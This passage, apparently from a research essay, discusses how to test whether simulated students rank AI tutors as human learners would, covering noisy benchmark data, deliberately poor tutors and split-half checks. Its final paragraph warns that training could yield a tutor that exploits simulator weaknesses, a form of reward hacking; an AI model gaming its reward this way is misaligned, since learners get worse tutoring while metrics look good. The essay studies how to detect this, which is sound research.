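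Researchers could do this test without recruiting anyone, by running *StudentBench*'s 12 AI tutors with a simulated student and comparing the gains with its public learning data, but the human gains are too close together to rank the tutors reliably. Their standard deviation across tutors is 1.3 points, and the reported confidence intervals suggest that chance alone would produce about 1.2. Even a simulator that reproduced each tutor's true effect could easily disagree with this ranking. The simulated gains in EDUARDO's tests were also close together, but researchers need only run more dialogues to measure those more precisely.

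A better set of tutors would therefore include some that differ a lot, with a few made deliberately bad to test for suspected flaws in the simulator. One might say only "try again", and another could give sound advice about the wrong misconception. If the simulated student learns as much from these as from good tutoring but people don't, the simulator is rewarding the wrong thing. Short sessions would be enough, and the learners could get proper tutoring afterwards.

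Existing comparisons of simulated and real students only partly answer the question. Niousha and colleagues compared how real and simulated programmers engaged with feedback, not how much they learned. In a classroom pilot, *Learning Engagement Assistant (LEA)* (2026) found that simulation predicted students' experience of a simple chat mode well. However, the simulation overestimated the tutoring mode for students who knew less and underestimated another aspect of the system. A simulator may therefore rank tutors correctly for one kind of learner or lesson but not for another.

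If the simulator and the human learners rank the tutors differently, noise in the human data may be the cause. Researchers should first split the human learners into two random halves and compare how each half ranks the tutors. If the halves disagree, the human data are too noisy to judge the simulator. If the halves agree with each other but not with the simulator, the simulated gains are a poor guide to choosing a tutor for these learners.

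If tutors rank similarly by simulated and human gain, simulated gain is useful for choosing among tutors like those tested. It may still be unsafe as a training reward, because training can produce a tutor that exploits weaknesses in the simulator that ordinary tutors don't. The test should therefore include versions of one tutor saved at several points in training. If human gain stalls at some point while simulated gain keeps rising, the simulator was a useful reward only until then.
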